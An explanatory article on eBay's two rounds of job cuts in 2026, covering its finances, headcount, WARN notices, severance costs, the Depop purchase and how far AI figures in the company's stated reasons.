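# eBay's 2026 job cuts and the role of AI

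## eBay's business and staff before 2026

In October 2026 eBay, the American online marketplace, announced that it would cut about 9% of its workforce. *eBay to cut about 1,000 jobs in second round of layoffs* (Betz, 2026) puts the number at about 1,000 jobs, while *eBay сократит 9% рабочей силы* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian report citing Reuters, puts it at about 1,100. This was the second round of cuts that year, after about 800 jobs in February. It came despite strong recent growth, according to *eBay Cuts 9% Of Workforce In Second Major Round Of Layoffs* (Morton, 2026).

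Much of the coverage grouped the cut with the technology layoffs that people link to AI. It is hard to judge whether it belongs with them without knowing how eBay makes money, how the business was doing, and what reasons the company had given for earlier job cuts.

### How eBay earns money

eBay started in San Jose, California, in 1995. It is a third-party marketplace: the goods belong to the sellers, and eBay supplies the site, the search engine, the checkout and the rules. At the end of 2025 it had about 2.5 billion live listings.

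eBay's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, divides the company's $11.1 billion revenue into two parts. Marketplace revenue was $9.1 billion. Most of it was commission, chiefly the "final value fee" that a seller owes when an item sells, and the rest included listing fees, shop subscriptions and shipping fees. Advertising brought in just under $2.0 billion, mainly from sellers who pay to have their listings shown more prominently.

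eBay does not report payments revenue separately. It runs the checkout, pays the bank and card charges, and earns some of the money back through foreign exchange fees. eBay told its stockholders that it expanded its payment options in 2024 with Klarna, Riverty and Venmo. Partner firms have provided more than $1 billion to sellers through eBay's lending programme, Seller Capital, since it began.

The usual measure of a marketplace's size is gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total value of the goods sold through it. eBay's GMV in 2025 was $79.6 billion, a little over half of it outside the United States. Its revenue was 13.94% of GMV, a share known as the "take rate". eBay's GMV figure includes shipping and taxes, and it does not subtract orders that buyers later return or cancel. Cancellations rose in 2025 as buyers and sellers adjusted to new US trade rules.

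An active buyer is an account that has paid for at least one transaction in the past twelve months, and one person may hold several accounts. eBay had 135 million active buyers at the end of 2025, up from 132 million in its *CEO Letter to Stockholders* for 2023. Over those two years, GMV grew by about 9% and active buyers by about 2%, so most of the growth in GMV came from higher spending per buyer, which rose from roughly $555 a year to $590.

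eBay publishes its profits in two versions. GAAP results follow generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules. Non-GAAP results are management's own adjusted version, and they leave out items such as share-based pay and restructuring charges. (A restructuring charge is the one-off cost of a reorganisation, here mostly severance and benefits.) The gap between the two can be wide. For the last quarter of 2022, eBay (2023) reported an operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, of 22.5% under GAAP and 29.9% on the non-GAAP measure.

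Job cuts look better in eBay's non-GAAP profit than in its GAAP profit, because severance lowers only the GAAP figure, while savings on wages raise both. GAAP net profit also includes changes in the value of eBay's stakes in other companies, which have little to do with running its marketplace. These changes added $1.8 billion in 2023 and subtracted $76 million in 2024.

### Strategy and growth under Jamie Iannone

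Jamie Iannone has been eBay's chief executive since 2020. When he took over, the company had for years been losing market share to Amazon and Walmart and selling off parts of its business, as Soper recounted in *EBay is cutting 1,000 jobs* (2024). Iannone stopped trying to compete in every category and looked for niches where eBay had an advantage. The company calls these "focus categories": collectibles, luxury goods, refurbished items, car parts and accessories, clothing and sneakers.

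Many of these goods are second-hand, and buyers have reason to worry that a watch is fake or that a brake disc won't fit their car. Much of the strategy is to offer services that address these worries. eBay authenticates eligible luxury goods and collectibles and supplies data on which parts fit which vehicle. Refurbished items come with standard condition grades and a warranty, and a partnership with the grading company PSA lets owners of trading cards have them graded and resell them. Used and refurbished goods accounted for 40% of GMV in 2023, according to eBay's *2023 Impact Report*.

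In 2025 eBay's shipping costs rose by $108 million, its customer support costs by $37 million and its authentication costs by $11 million.

For two years, eBay's total revenue grew little under the strategy. It rose from $9.8 billion in 2022 to $10.1 billion in 2023, which eBay reported as a 3% increase, and to $10.3 billion in 2024, up 2%. Quarterly revenue hardly changed during 2024, starting at $2.56 billion and ending at $2.58 billion.

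Growth then picked up sharply. In 2025, revenue rose 8% and GMV 7%, or 7% and 6% excluding exchange-rate movements ("FX-neutral" in eBay's terms). Year-over-year revenue growth increased from about 1% in the first quarter to 15% in the fourth, when revenue reached $2.97 billion. The focus categories grew faster than the rest of the site, and collectibles did particularly well in the United States. US revenue rose 11% and international revenue 5%.

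Advertising also helped, with revenue growing about 18% in 2025 on a like-for-like basis. eBay reported a 22% increase, partly because it moved some small items of revenue from the marketplace line to the advertising line that year.

eBay's revenue rose by $817 million in 2025, but its GAAP operating profit slipped from about $2.32 billion to $2.28 billion, and its operating margin fell from 22.5% to 20.5%. The company attributed the lower margin mainly to legal matters, restructuring and the cost of its shipping programmes, and it regards the first two as non-recurring. Spending on product development, which covers much of the engineering work, rose 11%, and eBay named employee-related costs as the main reason.

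### Headcount from 2022 to 2025

eBay reports its headcount, the number of people it employs at a given date, once a year. For the end of 2022 eBay (2023) gave a figure of about 11,600. Three years later it was 12,300.

| End of year | Employees | In the US | US share | Revenue per employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 11,600 | 6,800 | 59% | $844,000 |
| 2024 | 11,500 | 7,000 | 61% | $894,000 |
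| 2025 | 12,300 | 7,200 | 59% | $902,000 |

(The last two columns are simple divisions, using revenue for the full year. eBay rounds its headcount to the nearest hundred, so small differences mean little.)

eBay's staff numbers rose and then fell between the first two of these dates. The company had nearly 12,000 staff in January 2024, according to Michigan Public's *EBay to lay off 1,000 workers as tech job losses continue* (2024).

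eBay announced a total of about 1,500 job cuts in 2023 and 2024, but it finished 2025 with some 700 more people than it had at the end of 2022. If it carried out both cuts in full, it must have added around 2,200 people over the three years, besides replacing those who left through normal turnover. Some may have joined when eBay bought their companies.

eBay's headcount rose by about 800 in 2025, the same number of jobs it cut in February 2026. About 600 of the 800 were outside the United States. That alone does not amount to offshoring, which means moving jobs to a country where labour costs less, because US headcount also rose and the yearly totals do not show which countries or jobs were involved.

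The headcount figures above also leave out eBay's contractors, whom the company calls its "alternate workforce". eBay can take on contractors or let them go without changing those figures.

### The cuts of February 2023 and January 2024

In February 2023 eBay said it would cut about 500 jobs, or 4% of its staff, because consumers were spending less after the pandemic boom in online shopping, Soper reported. The total value of goods sold on eBay (GMV), on which it earns commission, was 12% lower in the last quarter of 2022 than a year before, or 6% lower at constant exchange rates.

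On 23 January 2024, Iannone told all employees in writing that eBay would cut about 1,000 roles, twice as many as in the first cut and an estimated 9% of its full-time staff. It would also reduce its use of contractors over the following months. He asked everyone in the US to work from home the next day, when managers would give people the news over Zoom.

His explanation was that "our overall headcount and expenses have outpaced the growth of our business". He also mentioned a difficult economy, and said that eBay needed to organise its teams for speed and bring similar work together. The letter did not mention AI. On the earnings call a month later, eBay described the aim of the cuts as "removing layers and simplifying execution". Management also spoke of making eBay a leader in generative AI for online commerce, but presented this as an investment separate from the job cuts.

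Revenue grew this time, by 3% in 2023, but the number of active buyers fell 3% in the twelve months to September. In the regulatory filing that accompanied the letter, *Form 8-K* (2024), eBay told investors to expect 2023 results at or slightly above the top of its earlier forecast, which had been modest. Staff numbers appear to have risen despite the 500 jobs cut in February. These figures fit Iannone's reason reasonably well.

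eBay expected a restructuring charge of $90 million to $110 million, nearly all of it for severance and other benefits, which works out at roughly $100,000 for each role. It planned to complete most of the cuts by the end of June 2024. The savings were to go into its strategic projects, and they were also meant to help it keep a promise that expenses would grow more slowly than revenue in 2024. Investors seem to have approved: the shares rose about 4.4% in early trading.

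On paper, eBay kept the promise comfortably, as operating expenses fell 5% in 2024 while revenue rose 2%. But most of that decline should not be credited to the job cuts. General and administrative costs, which include legal expenses and restructuring, fell by $282 million, more than the total decline of $253 million. eBay had also booked most of the severance for the January cut in its 2023 accounts, which made the fall in 2024 look larger. Product development spending is a better guide to savings on staff. It fell by 4%, or $65 million, but the 11% rise a year later more than reversed that.

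Narayan's *eBay to slash 1,000 jobs, scale back contracts* placed the 2024 cut in a wave of layoffs at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic, and Michigan Public gave much the same explanation. Neither attributed the cut to AI. The cut of October 2026 was nearly the same size, with each eliminating 1,000 jobs or slightly more, about 9% of the workforce. A cut of that size was therefore within eBay's normal range before anyone had reason to attribute it to AI.

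eBay made its rounds of job cuts in different circumstances, though HCAMag's *eBay cuts 800 jobs, extending tech’s long restructuring cycle* (2026), written after the February 2026 cut, treats them as a single story and describes eBay as giving the need to streamline and reset its costs as the reason each time. eBay cut jobs in 2023 because sales were falling, and in 2024 because its staff had grown faster than a sluggish business. Neither reason easily fits eBay at the end of 2025. Headcount had risen about 7% that year, but so had GMV, and revenue had risen 8%. Total costs, however, were still growing faster than revenue.

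## The two job cuts of 2026: numbers, timetable and places

On 26 February 2026 eBay said it would cut about 800 jobs, or 6% of its full-time employees. According to Bloomberg's *EBay Is Laying Off About 800 Workers, 6% of Global Workforce* (2026), the company said it wanted to "reinvest across our business and align our structure with our strategic priorities". This time it did not cite weak sales or a workforce that had grown faster than the business. It said it would keep hiring in key areas.

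The word "reinvest" suggests that eBay was cutting jobs in one part of the company to pay for spending or hiring in another. There was some sign of this in Canada. In April, Shopifreaks' *eBay is closing its San Francisco office when its lease expires* (2026) mentioned that eBay's Canadian business had moved into a new Toronto office and was hiring more people, partly for the live shopping service eBay Live. The figure of 800 counts only the jobs eBay cut, so the net fall in staff was probably smaller.

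eBay's statement did not name the priorities. Eurofound's *eBay, Internal restructuring in World* (2026), an entry in an EU agency's database of large restructurings, gives two examples: artificial intelligence and the purchase of Depop, an app for second-hand clothes that eBay had agreed to buy a week earlier. People Matters, a human resources publication, also set the cuts beside eBay's rising spending on AI and automation.

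Eurofound compiles its entries from the national press and company websites, so the mention of AI may be a journalist's interpretation of the statement rather than a reason eBay gave. Eurofound also describes AI as something for eBay to invest in, which is different from saying that eBay needs fewer employees because AI does their work.

### Sites and functions in February

The most exact information about the cuts' locations comes from WARN notices, which US federal or state law requires employers to give workers and authorities before mass layoffs. eBay filed two in California in February, covering 243 jobs at its San Jose headquarters and 28 in San Francisco, according to The Spokesman-Review's *eBay slashes hundreds of Bay Area jobs*. Eurofound expected about 50 job losses in Dublin, where eBay has its European headquarters, out of roughly 1,000 staff in Ireland.

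Together these sites account for about 320 of the 800 jobs. Morton's *eBay Layoffs Impact ~800 Employees as Company Moves More Positions Overseas* reports that employees also posted online about layoffs in Oregon, Utah and Texas, but it gives no numbers for those states. The locations of the remaining 480 or so jobs are not known.

Morton wrote in October that the February round included significant cuts to engineering, development, payments and finance positions at the California offices. She did not say how many jobs each function lost.

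eBay filed notices for its earlier rounds in the San Francisco Bay Area too, which makes it possible to check whether the region did unusually badly in February. The table sets the Bay Area numbers from The Spokesman-Review against eBay's worldwide totals.

| Round | Jobs cut worldwide | Bay Area jobs in WARN notices | Bay Area share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | about 500 | 189 | 38% |
| 2024 | about 1,000 | 391 | 39% |
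| February 2026 | about 800 | 271 | 34% |

(The newspaper also counts 102 Bay Area jobs in 2020. It gives a total of 949 for the four rounds, although its own figures add up to 953.)

The Bay Area's share was slightly lower than before, so the notices don't suggest that eBay targeted its Californian staff more in this round than in the previous two. Within the region, San Francisco seems to have had the deeper cut. An April notice covers 198 people at the office there. If those were all the remaining staff, the February layoffs had removed about one in eight jobs at the office, roughly twice the company-wide rate.

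### What a WARN notice requires and what it leaves out

The federal law behind these notices is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. The usual short version, which Layoff Alert's *eBay* repeats, is that employers with 100 or more employees must give 60 days' notice of a closure or mass layoff. But a large employer can lay off many people without triggering the law, because it counts jobs site by site. It works roughly as follows:

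1. The employer counts the jobs that a single site will lose within 30 days. The total for the whole company does not matter.
2. If the site or a unit within it is closing, the duty to give notice begins at 50 jobs. If the site is staying open, it begins at 500 jobs, or at 50 if those make up at least a third of the site's staff.
3. Above the threshold, the employer must write to the affected workers or their union, to a state agency and to the head of the local government, at least 60 days before the jobs end.
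4. An employer that gives too little notice can owe each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, up to a maximum of 60.

California's own law is stricter. It applies to any site that has had 75 or more employees in the past year. The employer must give notice if it lays off 50 or more people there within 30 days, however large the site is, or if it closes the site or moves it 100 miles or more.

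Federal law would have required a notice for the 243 layoffs in San Jose only if the headquarters had about 730 employees or fewer, which is unlikely for a company with 7,200 staff in the United States. But the layoffs were well above California's threshold. The 28 layoffs in San Francisco fell short of both thresholds, so eBay may have filed that notice by choice.

Oregon, Utah and Texas have no comparable law of their own, so eBay could have cut several dozen jobs at a large site in any of them without filing a notice. *eBay Layoffs*, a page that tracks the company's notices, lists three between February and April 2026, all from California, but this does not show that no jobs were cut in other states.

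According to CaliforniaWarn's *eBay Layoffs*, both of eBay's February notices give 25 February as the notice date and the date the layoffs took effect. These dates alone do not show whether eBay broke the 60-day notice rule, because employers often send people home at once and pay them for the 60 days, and some enter the last day of work as the effective date.

Public lists of notices generally show the employer, the address, the number of workers, the dates and whether the site is closing. CaliforniaWarn lists the departments in eBay's February notices as "Unknown". The notices themselves can include more detail, since the federal rules call for job titles and the number of people in each. Shopifreaks reported, for example, that eBay's April notice covered software engineers, applied researchers, directors and financial analysts.

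None of this explains why a job was cut. In either kind of notice, an employer does not have to say whether software or someone abroad will take over the work, or whether it will later hire for a similar role. The notices also leave out eBay contractors employed by other firms.

The April notice also shows that counting notices can overstate layoffs. eBay was closing its San Francisco office when the lease ran out on 30 September, and it planned to move the 198 people to San Jose, not lay them off. San Jose is about 50 miles away, too near for the move to count as a relocation under the Californian law, but closing an office can require a notice even when everyone keeps their job.

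LayoffTracker's *eBay Inc* nevertheless includes the same 198 people in "layoffs" taking effect on 30 September. *eBay Layoffs* adds them to the February figures to get 469 "workers affected", 42% of whom eBay meant to move. Miami Herald's *E-commerce giant shuts down office as layoffs rise* lists 243 and 28 layoffs, and a separate notice for 198 roles. eBay's actual job losses in the Bay Area in this period total 271.

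### How the rules differ in Ireland

A WARN notice informs people of a decision. In the European Union, by contrast, an employer planning a large number of redundancies must consult the employees' representatives on whether it can avoid some of the job losses and how it can soften the effects of the rest. The employer must seek an agreement with them before it makes the redundancies final, but it does not need their consent.

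In Ireland, these rules apply to a workplace of 300 or more people once the employer plans at least 30 redundancies within 30 days. The roughly 50 jobs in Dublin would pass that threshold if eBay cut them at one site and at about the same time. eBay would then have had to begin consulting at least 30 days before giving anyone notice of dismissal, and to notify the Irish government at least 30 days before the first job ended.

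The employer must give the representatives, in writing, its reasons for the cuts, the number and types of jobs at risk, the timetable, and how it will choose whom to dismiss. This is considerably more than a WARN notice contains, but it goes to the representatives and the government, and outsiders may never see it.

Eurofound says the restructuring began on 26 February and describes it as already under way, but calls the 50 Dublin job losses "expected". If the consultation rules applied, eBay could not lawfully have completed those redundancies on the day it announced them, and the final number may have changed during the talks.

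Britain, where Depop has its headquarters, has similar rules for employers making 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days. They must consult for at least 30 days, or at least 45 days for 100 or more redundancies. If the October cut included enough jobs at Depop or eBay's other European offices to trigger these rules, those jobs would end later than the American ones.

### Reports that work was moving overseas

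The headline of Morton's February article states as fact that eBay was moving jobs abroad, but her evidence for this round is thin. She quotes an anonymous post on the message board TheLayoff.com by someone who had lost their job along with half their team and who said that eBay was "moving out roles to india and Ireland". Morton allowed that AI might explain some of the cuts, for instance in customer support, but thought the post pointed to ordinary offshoring. eBay had not replied to her questions when she published.

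She had better evidence from 2025, when eBay itself announced that it would close its research and development operation in Israel, cutting more than 200 jobs by the first quarter of 2026, and move the work to a new centre in India. But most of the Israeli operation appears to have wound down during 2025, so its closure can explain only a small part of the February cut.

eBay's headcount outside the United States rose by about 600 in 2025, even though most of the job losses from the Israeli closure came that year. The company must therefore have added roughly 700 or 800 people elsewhere abroad. Some were presumably in India, but eBay gives no breakdown by country.

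The idea that eBay moved American jobs abroad fits Ireland less well. eBay expected the February round to cut about 5% of its staff there, not far below the rate for the whole company. It could still have moved some American roles to Dublin while cutting other jobs there.

Morton describes the people affected in February as mostly American, which may well be right. But that would not show offshoring, because 59% of eBay's employees already worked in the United States. If eBay had spread the cut evenly across its workforce, about 470 of the 800 jobs would have been American.

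Better evidence that eBay moved jobs abroad would be job advertisements or internal documents showing that it reopened the same roles in cheaper countries after closing them in the United States. eBay's next annual report will give a new split between American and foreign staff, but the purchase of Depop will make that split harder to interpret because it adds employees outside the United States even if eBay moved no jobs.

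For now, offshoring is a plausible explanation for some of the February job cuts. eBay had just done it with its Israeli operation, and an employee described it happening to their own team. It is impossible to tell how many of the 800 cuts it explains.

### The October announcement

Iannone told employees about the second round in a memo on the evening of Tuesday, 20 October. Reuters obtained a copy, and eBay confirmed the cut the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *eBay Cuts Around 1,000 Jobs After Telling Staff Its Strategy Is Working* (2026).

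eBay was to notify the affected employees in the coming days. Morton found anonymous posts on TheLayoff.com saying that Wednesday meetings with managers had already begun to appear in calendars. In January 2024, eBay had also announced job cuts before notifying the people affected.

Iannone announced "the difficult decision to reduce our workforce by approximately 9%". He wrote that "our strategy is working", but that the company had to make "thoughtful choices about where we focus and invest". Morton, drawing on Reuters, writes that the cuts were meant to simplify operations, sharpen priorities and move resources to areas with more potential for growth. A spokesperson told her that eBay wanted to keep operating "from a position of strength" and was "aligning our teams and resources with our top strategic priorities".

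The press quoted only a few sentences of the memo, and none of them mention AI. Their reasoning is similar to that of the February statement, in which eBay also referred to aligning the company with its "strategic priorities". Both times, eBay described a choice about where to put its money and did not say that the work itself had become unnecessary.

eBay's business was doing well. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $3.1 billion and GMV was $22.4 billion, both up 15% from a year earlier. Its shares had risen almost 40% since January, against about 12% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to now Finance (2026), a Hong Kong news site that relayed the Reuters report. *eBay 全球裁员 9%，约 1100 人受影响* (杨, 2026) notes that eBay's management did not mention the job cuts when it presented its results for the first two quarters.

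eBay disclosed less about places in October than outsiders had been able to piece together in February. It did not tell Morton which teams or offices would lose jobs, or whether it would move or refill any of the positions. She also asked how many people would go, and got no answer. Nor did eBay comment on whether GameStop, the video game retailer that had tried to buy it in May and wanted much lower costs, had influenced the decision.

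If the Bay Area accounted for the same share of the October cut as it did in 2023, 2024 and February 2026, it would lose roughly 340 to 430 jobs. The actual number could be quite different, because eBay may not follow the earlier pattern and had just closed its San Francisco office.

WARN rules would also affect the timing. American employees who learned of their layoff on Wednesday 21 October and received the full 60 days' notice would stay on the payroll until 20 December. People who heard later, or who came under European consultation rules, could still be employees at the end of the year, so eBay's headcount for December 2026 may include some people whose jobs are being cut.

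### Why some reports say 1,000 and others 1,100

The memo gave the cut as a percentage, and the press reported two different job totals. Reuters estimated about 1,100 by applying the percentage to the latest headcount eBay had published, 12,300 at the end of 2025. eBay told the news agency AFP on 21 October that the number was about 1,000, as 杨 reported, and Betz and IBTimes UK used that figure. 杨's article gives both totals, about 1,100 in the headline and about 1,000 in the text.

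Reuters's estimate was sensible, but it used a ten-month-old headcount that did not reflect the 800 jobs cut in February. Subtracting those jobs leaves 11,500 employees, and 9% of that is just over 1,000.

| Headcount | How it is reached | 9% of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12,300 | Published figure for the end of 2025 | 1,107 |
| 11,500 | The same, minus the 800 jobs cut in February | 1,035 |
| 11,900 | The same, plus 400 people from Depop (an invented number, for illustration) | 1,071 |

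eBay completed its purchase of Depop in July, between the two rounds, so Depop's staff may have raised the number of employees to which the 9% applied. The number of staff who joined is not public, nor is whether eBay included them when it calculated the percentage. Every 100 people added to the base would add nine jobs to the cut. For the cut to match Reuters's figure, Depop staff and new hires would together have had to make up for all 800 jobs lost in February, as well as for anyone who had left for other reasons.

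Rounding matters at least as much, because "approximately 9%" could mean anything from 8.5% to 9.5%. With 11,500 employees, that is about 980 to 1,090 jobs, a range that includes "about 1,000". With 12,300, it is about 1,050 to 1,170, so eBay would have had to round down by about 50 jobs or more. eBay also rounded loosely in February, when it described 800 jobs as 6% of its workforce, although they were 6.5% of the year-end headcount.

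eBay's own figure is better to use because the company knows how many people it employed in October, while Reuters had to estimate. It also fits the likely headcount more closely. The higher figure is not evidence that eBay cut more jobs than it said.

Ryan Cohen, GameStop's chief executive, said in a May interview that eBay did not need "11-and-a-half-thousand employees". This matches the estimate for the months after the February cut, but eBay also published a headcount of 11,500 for the end of 2024. Cohen may have been using the older number, so his remark does not confirm the estimate.

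### The two rounds together

The two cuts total about 1,800 jobs (about 800 plus about 1,000), or 14.6% of eBay's headcount at the end of 2025. With Reuters's figure for October, the total is about 1,900, or 15.4%. Either way, eBay decided within eight months to cut about 15% of the jobs it had at the start of the year.

This is slightly more than in the previous pair of cuts. The rounds of February 2023 and January 2024 together covered about 1,500 jobs, or 13% of the staff eBay had at the end of 2022.

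If eBay hired nobody and lost nobody else, 1,800 cuts would bring its headcount to 10,500. That is about 1,000 fewer than at the end of 2024, before it added 800 people in 2025. The reported headcount will probably be higher because of Depop's staff, continued hiring in some areas and any employees still serving out their notice. A figure of 11,000 or more in the next annual report would not mean that eBay had failed to carry out the cuts.

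## What the October cut costs and where eBay is putting the money

eBay expects the October cut to cost $130 million to $150 million, mostly in severance and employee benefits. It gave this estimate on 22 October, two days after Iannone's memo, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. According to Morton's *eBay Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), eBay will book most of the charge in the fourth quarter of 2026 and expects to have largely finished the cuts by March 2027.

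Companies listed in the US have four business days to report a restructuring after committing to it, if the charge is large enough to matter to investors. They must estimate the cost and give an expected completion date, but they don't have to estimate the savings, so outsiders often have to do that themselves.

### The cost per job

The charge comes to $130,000 to $150,000 per job for the roughly 1,000 jobs that Betz reports, or about $118,000 to $136,000 per job for 1,100. Both ranges are higher than in January 2024, when eBay (2024) expected to pay $90 million to $110 million for about 1,000 roles. At the midpoint of each year's range, and assuming 1,000 jobs both times, the cost per job rose 40% in less than three years.

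Ordinary pay rises are unlikely to explain all of that. The people leaving now may be more senior, have worked at eBay longer, or live in countries with more generous severance. The charge may also include more than severance. In 2024 eBay expected "substantially all" of that year's charge to be severance and post-employment benefits, whereas Morton describes the new charge as "primarily" severance and benefits.

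This average would probably be lower if the cut were mainly to lower-paid jobs such as customer support, where Morton thought in February that AI might explain some of the losses. Some of the 1,000 jobs could still be in support.

The charge will reduce eBay's fourth-quarter GAAP profit but not its adjusted (non-GAAP) profit. The reduction will be noticeable because eBay's third-quarter GAAP operating profit was only about $610 million.

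### How soon the savings could cover the charge

eBay does not appear to have published a savings figure for either of its 2026 cuts. What follows is therefore an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on what one assumes an average job costs.

If each job costs eBay $200,000 to $300,000 a year in salary, bonus, shares, benefits, payroll taxes and equipment, cutting 1,000 jobs would save $200 million to $300 million a year. eBay would then recover the charge in about five to nine months.

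| Yearly cost per job | Yearly saving on 1,000 jobs | Months to recover $130 million | Months to recover $150 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $175,000 | $175 million | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| $200,000 | $200 million | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| $250,000 | $250 million | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| $300,000 | $300 million | 5.2 | 6.0 |

The $175,000 row is based on an estimate eBay made in January 2015, when it announced 2,400 job cuts and expected them to save more than $300 million that year, as Digital Commerce 360 (2015) reported. That is at least $125,000 per job, or roughly $175,000 adjusted for US consumer price inflation since then. That figure is probably a little low, because eBay could not have saved a full year's pay on jobs it cut during the year. eBay also owned PayPal then, so the mix of jobs was different.

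Share awards provide another check. eBay's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $156 million of stock-based pay in the first quarter, equivalent to about $50,000 a year for each employee. Someone with a salary of $130,000 and an average share award would cost $180,000 before any bonus, health insurance or payroll tax. $200,000 looks like a reasonable assumption for office staff in the United States, but the average is lower because about two fifths of eBay's employees work in other countries, where pay is often lower.

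The size of the charge suggests the opposite. If nearly all of it is severance, the number of months eBay needs to recover it equals the average severance package, measured in months of an employee's cost. Nine months would be generous for an American company. Five or six is more plausible, and would put the average cost per job nearer $300,000. These checks aren't conclusive, but they make it likely that eBay will recover the charge within a year.

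Savings begin only when people leave the payroll, so most of the first year's savings will fall in 2027. The calculation also assumes that eBay doesn't refill the jobs, and it counts only the wages eBay stops paying. The company's total costs may not fall, because it intends to spend the money elsewhere.

### Alford's explanation and the third-quarter results

eBay's chief financial officer, Peggy Alford, explained the cut on the earnings call of 28 October. She linked it directly to freeing up resources for eBay's highest growth priorities, Morton reports. This is reallocation: cutting jobs in one part of a company to pay for spending or hiring in another. Iannone's memo had pointed in the same direction, but Alford made the connection between the jobs and the money plainer.

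She was presenting results that looked strong on sales and weaker on profit. In the table, the 2026 figures come from Morton. The 2025 figures come from eBay (2025) or, where marked "about", are calculated from the percentage change.

| Third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMV | $20.1 billion | $23.2 billion | +15% |
| Revenue | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion | +14% |
| Sales and marketing expense | about $607 million | $747 million | +23% |
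| GAAP operating margin | 20.4% | 19.2% | −1.2 points |
| Net income | about $596 million | $501 million | −16% |
| Free cash flow | about $805 million | $749 million | −7% |

(Morton gives the 2025 margin as 20.3%. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on equipment, buildings and similar assets.)

eBay's shares rose after the company reported better results than expected. GMV was about $766 million above the top of eBay's own forecast, and revenue beat expectations by $86 million. Adjusted earnings were $1.51 a share, up 12% from a year earlier and above the $1.41 analysts had expected, according to Turner (2026) in *Ebay Stock Rises After Strong Q3 Earnings Beat and Holiday Quarter Outlook*.

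Net income fell 16%, even though eBay earned more from running its business than a year before. Applying the operating margins to revenue gives a GAAP operating profit of about $610 million, up from about $570 million. The fall in net income must therefore come from items outside operations, such as tax, interest or changes in the value of eBay's investments. The October severance can't explain much of it, because the quarter ended three weeks before the announcement and eBay expected most of the charge in the next quarter.

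The slower growth without acquisitions is more relevant to the job cuts. eBay bought Depop in July and had also acquired Tise, a Norwegian second-hand marketplace. Excluding acquisitions and exchange-rate movements, GMV growth slipped from 14% in the second quarter to 13% in the third, and revenue growth fell from 14% to 11%. Both rates are still far above eBay's growth in 2023 and 2024.

The number of buyers is less encouraging. eBay reported 147 million active buyers, 11 million more than three months earlier, but all of the increase came from Depop and Tise. Without them, the number was 136 million, up 1% from a year earlier.

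Brian Pitz, an analyst at BMO Capital Markets, asked on the call how eBay would speed up buyer growth on its main marketplace. Alford replied that the number of U.S. buyers had risen 6% excluding acquisitions, but that weaker results abroad had partly offset this. She also expected buyer growth to follow GMV growth with a delay, because the buyer count covers the past twelve months.

### Where the extra revenue went

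In the first quarter of 2026, before eBay bought Depop, its revenue was $504 million (almost 20%) higher than a year earlier, but its operating profit was unchanged.

| First quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 2,585 | 3,089 | 504 |
| Cost of revenue | 697 | 802 | 105 |
| Sales and marketing | 536 | 673 | 137 |
| Product development | 393 | 450 | 57 |
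| General and administrative | 261 | 410 | 149 |
| Transaction losses | 81 | 138 | 57 |
| Operating profit | 611 | 611 | 0 |

(The table omits a small line for the amortisation of acquired assets, which fell by $1 million. Transaction losses come from things like fraud and refunds under eBay's buyer protection.)

Some of these increases may not last. General and administrative costs include restructuring and legal expenses. At October's cost per job, the 800 severance packages from February would come to $104 million to $120 million, which would account for most of the $149 million increase. However, eBay may have booked part of the February charge in 2025, just as it booked most of the January 2024 charge a quarter early.

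eBay has, however, kept raising its sales and marketing spending, which grew 26% in the first quarter and 23% in the third. The increases in those two quarters total about $277 million, roughly what eBay might save in a full year by cutting 1,000 jobs, so sales and marketing alone could use up the savings.

### Depop and live shopping

The largest item is Depop, which eBay agreed in February to buy from Etsy, another online marketplace. The deal had to pass regulatory reviews in Britain and Australia. It closed on 30 July for $1.4 billion, according to *eBay Q3 2026 Pre-Earnings Commentary & Highlights* (Morton, 2026).

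eBay paid for the purchase in cash, and it had $3.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. The job cuts did not fund the purchase, since savings of $200 million to $300 million a year would take about five to seven years to cover the price.

The job cuts are more likely to help pay for running and promoting Depop. The banks Wells Fargo and Citizens lowered their ratings on eBay's shares before its second-quarter results, citing Depop's rising marketing costs and competition from Vinted, a European rival in second-hand clothes. In October Alford said eBay had made its marketing for the main site more efficient and could redirect more resources to Depop. But Depop can't fully explain the growth in eBay's marketing costs, which was faster in the first quarter, before eBay owned Depop.

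eBay Live, where sellers present goods over live video and viewers buy as they watch, is another of the priorities. eBay has run advertising campaigns for it, given buyers discounts and offered some sellers a commission of 0% if they start streaming. It faces competition from Whatnot, a company that specialises in this kind of selling.

It is hard to tell what eBay is getting for the money. The company reported that GMV on eBay Live grew eightfold, but Morton points out that its vague statistics make the size of the business difficult to measure. The full cost is also hard to see, because advertising appears as an expense while a waived commission only reduces revenue. Waived commissions may be one reason eBay's revenue grew more slowly than its GMV in the third quarter.

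### Spending on AI

At a Goldman Sachs event in September, eBay presented AI as a source of growth alongside eBay Live, advertising, Depop and sales between private individuals, according to Morton's *eBay Touts “New” Growth At Goldman Sachs* (2026). So when Alford spoke of growth priorities a few weeks later, AI may well have been one of those she had in mind.

eBay's income statement has no separate line for AI, so it is impossible to say how much of the money goes there. Capital spending, the money eBay puts into property and equipment, fell from $111 million to $72 million in the first quarter of 2026. It would probably have risen sharply if eBay were cutting jobs to build its own AI data centres.

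That is only one quarter, and equipment purchases are often uneven. eBay could also rent computing power or pay other companies to use their AI models, and would record the cost under product development or cost of revenue. Product development spending rose 15% in the first quarter, but it includes engineers' pay and much else besides AI.

Some of the savings could be going into AI, but the figures much more strongly suggest that the money is going into marketing, because eBay reports both the amount it spends on marketing and a large increase in that spending.

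### Why a growing company would cut jobs

A company can grow quickly and still have more people than it wants in some teams. If eBay wants to advertise Depop in Britain without its total costs rising by the full amount, it has to spend less on something else, and staff are one of its larger costs.

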